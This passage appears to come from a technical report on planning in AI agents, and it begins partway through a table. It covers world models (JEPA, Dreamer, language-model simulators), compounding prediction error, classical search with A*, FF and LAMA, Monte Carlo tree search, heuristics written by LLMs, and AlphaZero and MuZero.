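|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 40 | 36% |
| 80 | 13% |
| 200 | 0.6% |

Such a rule would almost never come up in five games, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used, so their method depends heavily on complete written rules. A high accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem, because the new rule matters in less than 1% of the states that the planner visits. A program that gets all of those states wrong can still be more than 98% accurate.

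More examples didn't solve the problem. Aguilar Martín gave the language models 54 real transitions that showed the rule in action and 12 rounds of revision, but neither the small nor the large version of GPT-5.4 added the rule to its program. With 120 artificial examples, the large model's program became almost entirely wrong. Adding the rule to the written description fixed it immediately. This failure to infer a rule from examples may be specific to the GPT-5.4 family, the only one in the study, but the formula holds for any model.

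Errors are easier to detect if the tests include competent play. Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information to test this. In that game, 2,000 random games exposed no error in a program that then lost every match. Replacing one random game with one played by a reliable planner exposed the error. An agent in a new domain lacks the true rules that this planner had, but it can still compare its program with what happens in the real games it plays.

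### Learning to predict in a compressed state space

Nobody can write complete rules for how a cloth folds or how a cup slides when a gripper nudges it, but a network can learn to predict both from recordings. The most direct approach is to predict the next camera image, but an image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. An alternative is to compress each image and predict only the compressed version.

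An *encoder* network E turns an observation o into a much shorter list of numbers z, called a *representation*. A *predictor* network P then takes the representation and an action a and estimates the next representation:

zₜ = E(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the distance between the prediction ẑₜ₊₁ and the representation of what happened, E(oₜ₊₁). Yann LeCun proposed this design in 2022 and called it the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Training can fail if the encoder learns to give every image the same representation, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two standard remedies. One penalises representations that lack variety, and the other takes the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

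To plan, a robot needs a picture of the goal, such as a photograph of the finished tower. It looks for a sequence of actions that it predicts will lead to a representation close to that of the picture. A common method is to try many random sequences in the model, keep the best few, try variations on those, and repeat. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*.

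Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the best-known system of this type. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and its predictor from a small amount of robot data. According to the paper, it could use robot arms to reach for, grasp, pick up and place objects in two laboratories that did not appear in its robot data. These skills are basic, but the goal pictures were also new, and the system needed no further training.

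Compression also makes planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, reports that planning with *V-JEPA 2* takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a similar system that generates images. Even 16 seconds is too slow for tasks that require quick reactions, such as catching an object.

Agents in the *Dreamer* series practise on sequences generated by a learned world model until they have a good policy, then act without searching. MuZero, a game-playing program, does search in its learned model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces the fourth version of Dreamer, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned entirely from recordings and did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data. Practising in the world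 model also gave better results than copying the recorded players.

The model has two billion parameters, and its developers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 specialised chips, which is a lot of computing power for a single game. The result is strong evidence that an agent can learn a long task in imagination, but it provides little evidence about new domains, because Minecraft's rules were the same in training and in the test.

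Learned models for robots remain limited. *Value-guided action planning* calls the planning performance of JEPA models "promising yet still limited". One problem is that the distance between the representations of two states need not match the number of actions it takes to get from one to the other. A gripper just behind a cup may look close to the goal even though it has to back away and come round the other side. A model that predicts a single outcome also can't represent two possible futures, such as a tower falling left or right. *VJEPA* (2026) predicts probabilities instead, but so far only in theory and in toy experiments.

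Developers are now testing whether more data and larger networks will help. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) keeps *V-JEPA*'s encoder fixed and trains larger predictors on recordings from many kinds of robot. It measures how prediction improves with network size and the amount of data, which should show whether scale alone is enough.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also predict the result of an action directly, in words. For example, the agent describes the situation and asks the model what it would see if it opened the fridge. This takes no preparation, so it is attractive for new domains.

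In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such predictions are. They prompted leading language models of the time with three examples, and separately trained small models on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded episodes per environment. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. They also let agents act in environments simulated by the trained models, then replayed the same actions in the real environments. The last column of the table shows the success rate of these replays divided by that of agents that acted in the real environment from the start.

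| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained 7-billion-parameter model | Replay success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The trained simulators perform impressively in worlds with strict rules but less well in the online shop, where a search can return almost anything. But in the first two environments, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed drawers, which an agent would not normally know. Tens of thousands of training episodes are also available only in a familiar domain. For an agent in a new domain, the relevant column is the one for prompted models, and even the best of those models failed to match the real response in 23%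 of its predictions on household tasks.

Exact wording is a crude standard for judging a simulator, though. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that a simulator should lead the agent to the same decision as the real environment would. One wrong digit in the price on a simulated shop page can ruin a purchase, even if a hundred wrong words elsewhere would not affect it. A simulator can also predict only what changes, which takes less computation. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web page may contain thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a click typically changes only a few elements.

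Better predictions have so far brought only modest gains in planning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built a simulator that stores the real outcome of each action, retrieves similar cases when it predicts, turns its mistakes into written rules, and withholds low-confidence predictions. With the language model Gemma-4-26B, the exact accuracy of its predictions in ALFWorld rose from 3.6% to 52.9%, but the success rate of an agent using them rose only from 23.9% to 26.1%. In ScienceWorld, the success rate rose more, from 44.4% to 52.2%.

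For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the same simulator raised success in two settings and lowered it in two, but all four differences could be due to chance. A strong model can already predict most of what the simulator would. Cruder simulators hurt performance, and one cut GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld from 50% to 30.6%.

Even when a world model's predictions are accurate, an agent may not use them well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions, so that in tasks such as Sokoban every prediction was right. Most of the nine models tested did slightly worse on average with the copy than without it, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Some hardly ever used the copy, and others misread its results. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer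 ones may well do better.

Simulation seems to help most when it draws on experience. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues had an agent extract short facts from each episode, such as which squares of a frozen lake are holes, and use them when simulating the next episode. This agent collected more reward than agents that searched without such facts.

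### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for agents. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 and now builds world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the stake at $1.03 billion.

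LeCun starts from the premise that planning requires predicting the results of actions. Much of what a robot has to predict is seldom put into words, so text is a poor source for learning it. Video contains this information, but also a lot of unpredictable detail, such as the movement of leaves. He therefore argues that an agent should learn representations that leave such detail out. He proposes several levels of representation, from fine ones for predicting the next moment to coarse ones for predicting the distant future. *VJEPA* notes that this proposal specifies neither a training objective nor a learning algorithm.

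The best reply is that agents need world models but don't need this kind. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a general enough agent will contain a world model whatever its design. Language models can learn to simulate text environments almost perfectly, and they can write accurate programs for games they have never seen. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of its PlanBench tasks without a separate world model. These results make it hard to call language models a dead end for tasks that text can describe.

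LeCun's argument is much stronger for robots. No written description captures how a particular cup will slide, and *V-JEPA 2* shows that a model trained mostly on video can guide an arm in an unfamiliar room. But moving a few objects falls far short of the general competence he has in mind, and a robot could use a language model to choose its goals and a learned predictor to move its arm.

### How prediction errors grow, and what replanning can fix

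A model that predicts one step accurately can be useless for predicting a hundred. If it predicts each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a wrong state never leads back to the right one, then the chance that an imagined sequence of H steps is entirely correct is pᴴ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
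| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

This calculation underestimates how often plans succeed, because many errors are harmless. The WebShop simulator is 79% accurate, so only 31% of five-step sequences would be free of errors, yet replayed plans succeeded two thirds as often as real ones.

With continuous quantities, such as the position of an arm, small errors can also feed on themselves. If each prediction adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after H steps is

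ε × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

With ε = 1 millimetre and L = 1.1, the error is 16 millimetres after ten steps and over 160 millimetres after thirty, enough for the arm to miss the block.

Replanning after each action keeps prediction errors from building up, because the agent observes the real state and starts its next prediction from there. Each of the arm's moves then depends on a prediction that is one millimetre off, however long the task is. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the model is 99% accurate, and every wrong prediction causes a wrong move. A fixed plan succeeds 74% of the time. If the agent replans and can undo nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting harm, and the success rate rises to 0.999³⁰, or 97%. Replanning requires some extra moves and 30 rounds of planning.

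Experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. Erasing their simulator's memory before each episode lowered its exact accuracy in ScienceWorld from 52% to 21%, but erasing it before each planning task lowered the agents' success rate by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues explain that a wrong forecast matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct once it sees the result. Their agents also had five attempts at each task and kept their memory between attempts, which further reduced the effect.

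Replanning can't undo an irreversible action, and it doesn't help with an error that recurs in every prediction. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, the agent with the incomplete program searched again from the true position before every move but still lost more often than it won. The missing rule took effect only when the game ended, which was too late for the agent to replan.

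## Searching for a plan

An accurate world model predicts what a sequence of actions will do, but the agent still has to find a sequence that reaches the goal. Trying them all soon becomes hopeless. If every state allows b actions, there are bᵈ sequences of d actions. With ten actions to choose from, a program that tries a million sequences per second would need these times:

| Actions in the plan | Sequences | Time |
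|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Different sequences often lead to the same state, so the program can save work by discarding any state it has already reached. For three blocks, this leaves at most 13 states to examine. But twenty blocks have more than 3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, so discarding repeats isn't enough. Planners therefore use a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to examine first.

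### Solving the three-block task with A*

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard method for finding shortest plans. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published it in 1968. For every state it reaches, it computes

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the moves still needed. The sum f estimates the length of the shortest plan that passes through the state. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f, applies every legal action and adds the results to the list, leaving out any state that it had already reached by an equally short route. It stops when the state it takes from the list satisfies the goal.

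In the three-block task, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A simple heuristic is the number of goals not yet met. At the start neither is met, so f = 0 + 2 = 2. Moving C to the table or onto B meets no goal, so f = 1 + 2 = 3. Moving B onto C meets one goal, so f = 1 + 1 = 2, and A* examines that state first. This move is bad because it leaves A underneath both other blocks, and the only legal next move is to put B back on the table, which returns to the start. A* then turns to the states with f = 3 and finds the plan after examining four to six states in all, depending on how it breaks ties.

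A better estimate comes from the *delete relaxation*, an easier version of the task in which actions add facts but never remove any. A block that moves is then in its old place and its new place at once, and a clear block stays clear whatever lands on it. The heuristic is the length of the shortest plan for this easier task:

- At the start, the relaxed plan moves C off A, A onto B and B onto C, so h = 3. The last two moves can come in either order, because putting A on B doesn't stop B from moving.
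- With C on the table, only the moves of A and B remain, so h = 2.
- With C on B, C must come off B before A and B can move, so h = 3.
- With B on C, the relaxed plan moves B off C, C off A and A onto B, so h = 3. The real task needs a fourth move to put B back on C. The relaxation misses it because "B is on C" never stops being true.

| State | g | Unmet goals: h | Unmet goals: f | Relaxation: h | Relaxation: f | True distance |
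|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C on the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C on B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B on C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With the relaxation, A* goes to the state with C on the table, since its f is 3 and the others have 4. From there, moving B onto C gives f = 2 + 1 = 3, and every other move gives at least 4. Moving A onto B then reaches the goal with f = 3 + 0 = 3. A* examines three states before the goal, all of them on the plan's path.

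A* always returns a shortest plan if its heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the distance. Suppose A* were about to return a five-move plan when a four-move plan exists. Some state on the shorter plan would still be on the list with an f of at most 4, so A* would have taken that state first. Both heuristics are admissible here. Each move can meet at most one goal, so the number of unmet goals can't exceed the number of moves still needed. Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan can't be longer than the shortest real one. A* therefore finds a plan of the same length with either heuristic, though the amount of search can differ.

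### FF and LAMA

The exact relaxed distance often takes too much computation to find. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even without delete lists (*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, 2011). Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, describe a planner that instead finds a relaxed plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily the shortest one. FF dates from 2000 and outperformed every other fully automatic system at that year's planning competition.

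FF computes its estimate in two passes. The first pass starts with the facts that are true now and adds every fact that an applicable action could add, one layer at a time, until all the goals have appeared. In the three-block task, "A is clear" and "B is on C" appear in the first layer after the start, and "A is on B" in the next. The second pass works backwards from the goals and picks an action for each fact it needs, which gives the three actions counted above. It never has to undo a choice, because actions in the relaxed task can't interfere with each other.

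Building an explicit relaxed plan avoids counting shared work twice. If two dishes both need a hot oven, the relaxed plan has three actions, one to turn on the oven and one to bake each dish. An earlier planner called HSP estimated the number of actions for each goal separately and added the estimates, so it would have counted turning on the oven twice and estimated four.

FF then uses a search that *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) calls *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, it looks one action ahead, then two, and so on until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It commits to that state and repeats the process. To save time, it considers only actions that the relaxed plan marks as helpful. In the three-block task, each action lowers the estimate, from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. In other domains, FF can commit to a state from which the goal is unreachable. It then starts over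 with a complete search, which is slower.

LAMA, which won its track of the 2008 competition, combines an FF-style estimate with one based on *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "A is clear" is a landmark for the three-block task, because nobody can move A while C is on it. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) explains that LAMA keeps a separate queue of states for each estimate and alternates between the queues, so that one estimate can help where the other is misleading.

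LAMA first looks for any valid plan with *greedy best-first search*, which always examines the state with the lowest h and ignores g. It then looks for better plans with a variant of A* that uses

f′ = g + w × h

where w is a weight of at least 1. A large w makes the search almost greedy. LAMA lowers w step by step and continues until it runs out of time or states, so it has a usable plan early and often a shorter one later. Richter and Westphal also found that making the FF estimate account for the cost of each action, which sounds like an obvious improvement, made LAMA solve fewer tasks.

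Neither planner needs training in a domain, because both compute their estimates from the preconditions and effects in the PDDL files. Replacing every name in the files with a random string wouldn't affect either planner.

A cruder estimate can still be good enough if it is fast. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, tested 19 hand-made heuristics in the same greedy search on 720 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. FF's heuristic solved 350 tasks, and search without guidance solved 116. Counting unmet goals, which misleads A* even in a problem with three blocks, solved 334. This count takes almost no time to compute, so the search can examine many more states.

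### Monte Carlo tree search

In many tasks, an action has several possible results, or an opponent chooses every other move. A single sequence of actions is then not enough, and A* in its ordinary form doesn't apply. Monte Carlo tree search, which the code-writing agent of Lehrach and colleagues used for its board and card games, estimates how good each action is by running simulations:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the most promising actions through the states in the tree until reaching an action that no simulation has tried.
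2. Add the state that this action leads to.
3. Play on from there with random or simple moves, and record the result.
4. Include the result in the average of every action on the route.

After the last simulation, the agent usually takes the action that the search tried most often.

"Promising" needs a definition, because an action with a poor average may just have been unlucky. UCT, a rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, picks the action a with the highest value of

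Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of a so far, n(a) is the number of simulations that chose it, and N is the number that passed through the state. The second term is a bonus for actions with few simulations, and the constant c sets its size. Suppose that N = 100, c = 1, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Action | Simulations | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
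| Left | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Right | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next simulation goes right, even though that action has the worst average. If the action keeps losing, its total falls. After four losses in a row, the total is 0.86 and the search switches to the middle action.

Sampling suits tasks that involve chance, opponents or hidden information, and tasks for which the agent has a simulator but no useful heuristic. The agent can also stop at any time and use the averages it has. But random play works poorly when only a few exact sequences succeed. If a puzzle has ten actions per state and a single solution of 20 moves, a random 20-move sequence solves it once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, and until then every average is zero. A* with a good heuristic is far better for such puzzles. Game programs such as AlphaZero guide sampling with a trained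 network to make it more efficient.

### Searching over a language model's thoughts

In 2023, researchers began to apply tree search to the text that language models write. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a state is a partial solution and an action is one more step of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes three next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and rates each result as sure, maybe or impossible. A program drops the impossible ones and has the model continue the best of the rest. After 13 − 9 = 4, one solution continues with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

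This idea was useful for models that could only write one line of reasoning from start to finish, but it takes a lot of compute because the program must call the model repeatedly. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that Tree of Thoughts solved 69% of Game of 24 puzzles. A method that put worked examples of search, including dead ends, into a single prompt solved 71%, even though Tree of Thoughts used more compute. The game is a weak test of planning. It has three steps with at most 48 options each, so an ordinary program has fewer than 111,000 sequences to try.

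A fairer comparison gives every method the same budget. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) did this by limiting the number of thoughts the model could generate in tests on blocks, logic questions and sorting. A search guided by the model's own probabilities did at least as well as the two methods from the original Tree of Thoughts work. This result helps in choosing between tree searches, but it doesn't show that tree search beats a reasoning model that uses the same compute on one long chain of thought.

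There are reasons to doubt that it would. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) notes that the branches of such trees often contain the same idea in different words, which wastes computation. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) proposes changes to Monte Carlo tree search so that larger budgets improve its answers to school mathematics problems, as they should in any search. Reasoning models can now propose a step, reject it and go back within a single answer, so Tree of Thoughts is mostly of historical interest.

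### Language models that write the heuristic

Calling the language model a few times per domain and leaving the search to an ordinary program takes much less computation. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write a heuristic as a Python function. The prompt contained the domain's PDDL file, a small and a large instance, two example heuristics from other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times, ran each function on 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most.

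The test consisted of 90 larger tasks in each of eight domains. In the blocks domain, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. Every planner in the table used greedy best-first search with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best hand-made heuristic | C++ | 324 |
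| Learned from training tasks in each domain | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The R1 heuristics did best even though they run in Python, which is much slower than C++. They cost about $0.77 per domain. A bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, because the search program checks every action against the rules.

R1's heuristic for blocks counts every block that isn't where the goal requires or that sits above such a block. It then doubles the count because picking up and putting down are separate actions in this version of the domain. In the three-block task, this gives 6 at the start, 4 with C on the table, and 6 after either of the other moves. These values are twice the relaxation's and take only a few lines of code to compute.

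R1's heuristic had its largest advantage in Spanner, where a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners and tightens nuts at the end. It solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while each of the six hand-made C++ heuristics solved 30. The delete relaxation is badly misleading here because it treats used spanners as still usable and the worker as never leaving any part of the corridor, so one spanner seems enough for all the nuts. R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut. In Floortile, it did worse than FF, solving 4 tasks to FF's 10 in the same Python planner.

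Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, repaired heuristics instead of making 25 independent attempts. They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, which moves to any neighbouring state with a lower estimate and never goes back. A program searched for a state where hill climbing would get stuck and gave it to the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then rewrote the function.

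One such state was the deadlock in which A is on C, B is on D, and the two upper blocks must change places. The model's first heuristic gave this state an estimate of 4, two actions for each misplaced block. Picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, because the function added a penalty for the blocked destination only after a block was picked up. Hill climbing had no better state to move to. The repaired function detected the deadlock from the start and gave it 6, so picking up a block lowered the estimate.

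With a limit of five minutes per task, the repaired heuristics solved 623 of 900 tasks on average. Heuristics written by the same model using the older method solved 573 with greedy best-first search, and FF's heuristic solved 298. Repair took 3.4 attempts per domain on average. Hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 test runs, and all other failures were timeouts. A heuristic this good is close to the general strategies described earlier, because following it involves hardly any search.

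Each of these heuristics is specific to one domain, so the tests measure success on new instances within that domain. An agent in a new domain could still use the method if it had the rules and some practice tasks. Gestrin and Seipp instead evolved heuristics for any domain. Language models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and the system kept the ones that solved more tasks or solved them faster. Each run cost between $16 and $33. The best program solved 368 of the 720 tasks in domains not used for training, compared with 352 for the best hand-made heuristic. That lead is probably somewhat inflated, because they chose the program by its test results. The program was also a variant of FF, which the models had evidently memorized.

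None of these heuristics guarantees a shortest plan. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) keeps that guarantee by having the model write a program that chooses which facts to keep. The planner ignores all other facts and computes exact distances in the smaller task, which can't exceed those in the full task. With these estimates, A* solved 61 of 210 tasks, while the best existing method solved 75. The existing method's lead came entirely from one domain, about a lift, where it solved 20 tasks and the new method solved 4.

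This approach doesn't require PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes both the tasks and the heuristics in the programming language Rust, and some of those tasks are hard to express in PDDL.

### Language models that write the whole planner

A language model can also write a program that produces plans directly, as unstack-and-rebuild does for blocks. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to evolve such programs. It shows the model some of the best programs so far and asks it to combine and improve them. GenePlan then runs each new program on 5 to 10 training tasks, checks the plans with a validator and keeps the ten programs with the shortest plans. It repeats this for ten generations.

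Murray and colleagues tested the result on 30 tasks in each of eight domains, including parcel packing, ferries, lifts and two that they invented. The program's score for a task is the length of the best plan that any method found, divided by the length of the program's own plan, or zero if the program found no plan.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| LAMA, 30 minutes per task | 0.93 |
| GenePlan | 0.91 |
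| GPT-4o writing a program without evolution | 0.64 |
| A* with an admissible heuristic, 30 minutes per task | 0.42 |

GenePlan's programs solved every task, in about half a second each, and cost an average of $1.82 per domain to develop. In the invented domains, they nearly matched LAMA on trading (0.92 against 0.93) but did clearly worse on managing researchers (0.71 against 1.00). A* scored so low because it often ran out of time, and it solved no tasks in three domains.

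The approach has two serious weaknesses. When Murray and colleagues replaced the names in the PDDL files with labels such as "action1", GenePlan solved no tasks. GPT-4o evidently relied on what the names meant, though a newer model might not. GenePlan also solved nothing in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the goal unreachable and no simple strategy is known. LAMA solved most of those tasks.

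### Choosing a search method

The choice depends mainly on the world model, the goal and the cost of a mistake.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The model is exact, the goal is stated, and any valid plan will do | Greedy search with heuristics such as those of FF and LAMA |
| The same, but the plan must be shortest | A* with an admissible heuristic |
| The simulator is accurate, but the task involves chance or an opponent | Monte Carlo tree search |
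| The model is approximate, and the agent can undo its actions | A short search, one action, then a new search from the observed result |
| The model is approximate, and some actions are irreversible | Search for a plan that puts off irreversible actions, and check the model before taking one |
| Nobody has stated the goal | Exploration first, because a search can't tell when it has succeeded |

LAMA finds a valid plan first, then improves it while time remains. This is usually a better default than A*, even when a short plan is worth some extra computing, because A* may return no plan.

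If the agent will face many tasks in one domain, a language model can write a heuristic or a complete planner for it. Murray and colleagues estimate that developing such a program saves time over the LAMA planner after 2 trading tasks, but only after 355 hiking tasks, because LAMA already solves hiking tasks in under three seconds. A heuristic is safer than a complete planner when the domain has dead ends, because the search can backtrack from them before the agent acts.

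## Training a neural network to plan

A heuristic written as a short program contains only what a person or a language model could put into code. In chess, people refined such programs for decades. A neural network can instead learn to guide search, using examples that search produces.

### How search trained AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go starting from only the rules. Its network took a position s and produced a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop:

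1. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from the current position. The probabilities p guide which moves it tries, and the estimate v takes the place of playing on with random moves.
2. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move according to π.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with result z.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p gets closer to π and v gets closer to z.
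5. The program plays more games with the updated network.

Step 4 reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Suppose that the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The search finds that the first move loses a piece, and ends with π = 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The middle term is then 1.26, and it would reach its minimum of 0.69 if p matched π. The search can correct the network because it judges a move by positions several moves later, when the lost piece is already off the board. Once the network has learned to prefer the second move, the next search can start from that preference and spend its simulations on later problems.

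The search chooses moves with a variant of UCT that includes the network's probability, called the *prior* P(a). Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it as

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × (c₁ + ln((N + c₂ + 1) / c₂))

with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The last factor stays close to 1.25 unless N runs into the thousands. With the same simulations and averages as in the UCT example, and the priors from above, the totals are:

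| Action | Simulations | Average | Prior | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Right | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

UCT sent the next simulation right because that action had the fewest simulations. Here the next simulation goes left because the network gave the right-hand action a low prior. If that prior had been 0.60, the action's total would be 1.08 and the search would try it next.

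Because of this selectivity, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. But it needed a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero could handle new positions under familiar rules, which is the lowest of the four levels of novelty.

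### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, from 2019, replaced them with three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The function h turns what the agent has seen into a list of numbers, g predicts the next list and the reward after an action, and f gives move probabilities and a value. Training runs the model five steps ahead and compares its outputs with the real rewards, the search's move probabilities and the later results. The numbers only have to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves. They don't have to describe the board or match an encoding of the next observation, as they would in a JEPA model.

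MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari video games. It wasn't given the rules, but it had to play each game an enormous number of times to reach this level, so it is a poor guide to how an agent could handle a game it has never played.

By the end of training, MuZero gained little from search in the Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at about 100 simulations. It played well even with a single simulation, when the network alone chose the action. They suggest that the network had already learned most of what search could add. In Go, longer searches continued to help.

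### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measured how much strength chess programs lose without search. The programs included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, and the researchers' own network.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
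| AlphaZero, values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Leela, values only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. AlphaZero's rating lead with search gives it an expected score of about 94% against its own value network. Search therefore still improved play, even for networks that had learned from millions of searches.

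To train their network, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish rate every legal move in every position from ten million human games. The 15.3 billion ratings would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce. The 270-million-parameter network learned to predict these ratings and played the move with the highest predicted rating. Stockfish had done all the search before training. In fast games on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

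Memorization can't explain this strength, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. One weakness of the network was that its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The program around it checked one move ahead for repetitions, but couldn't prevent an opponent from forcing one later.

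The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Many moves then had ratings near 100%, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all rated above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from a search program, but only in positions the network had nearly won.

### Search outside and inside a language model

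In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) later compared two ways of adding search to a language model. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of board games. It could list legal moves, rate them and write out the next position. Without search, its estimated chess rating was 2923.

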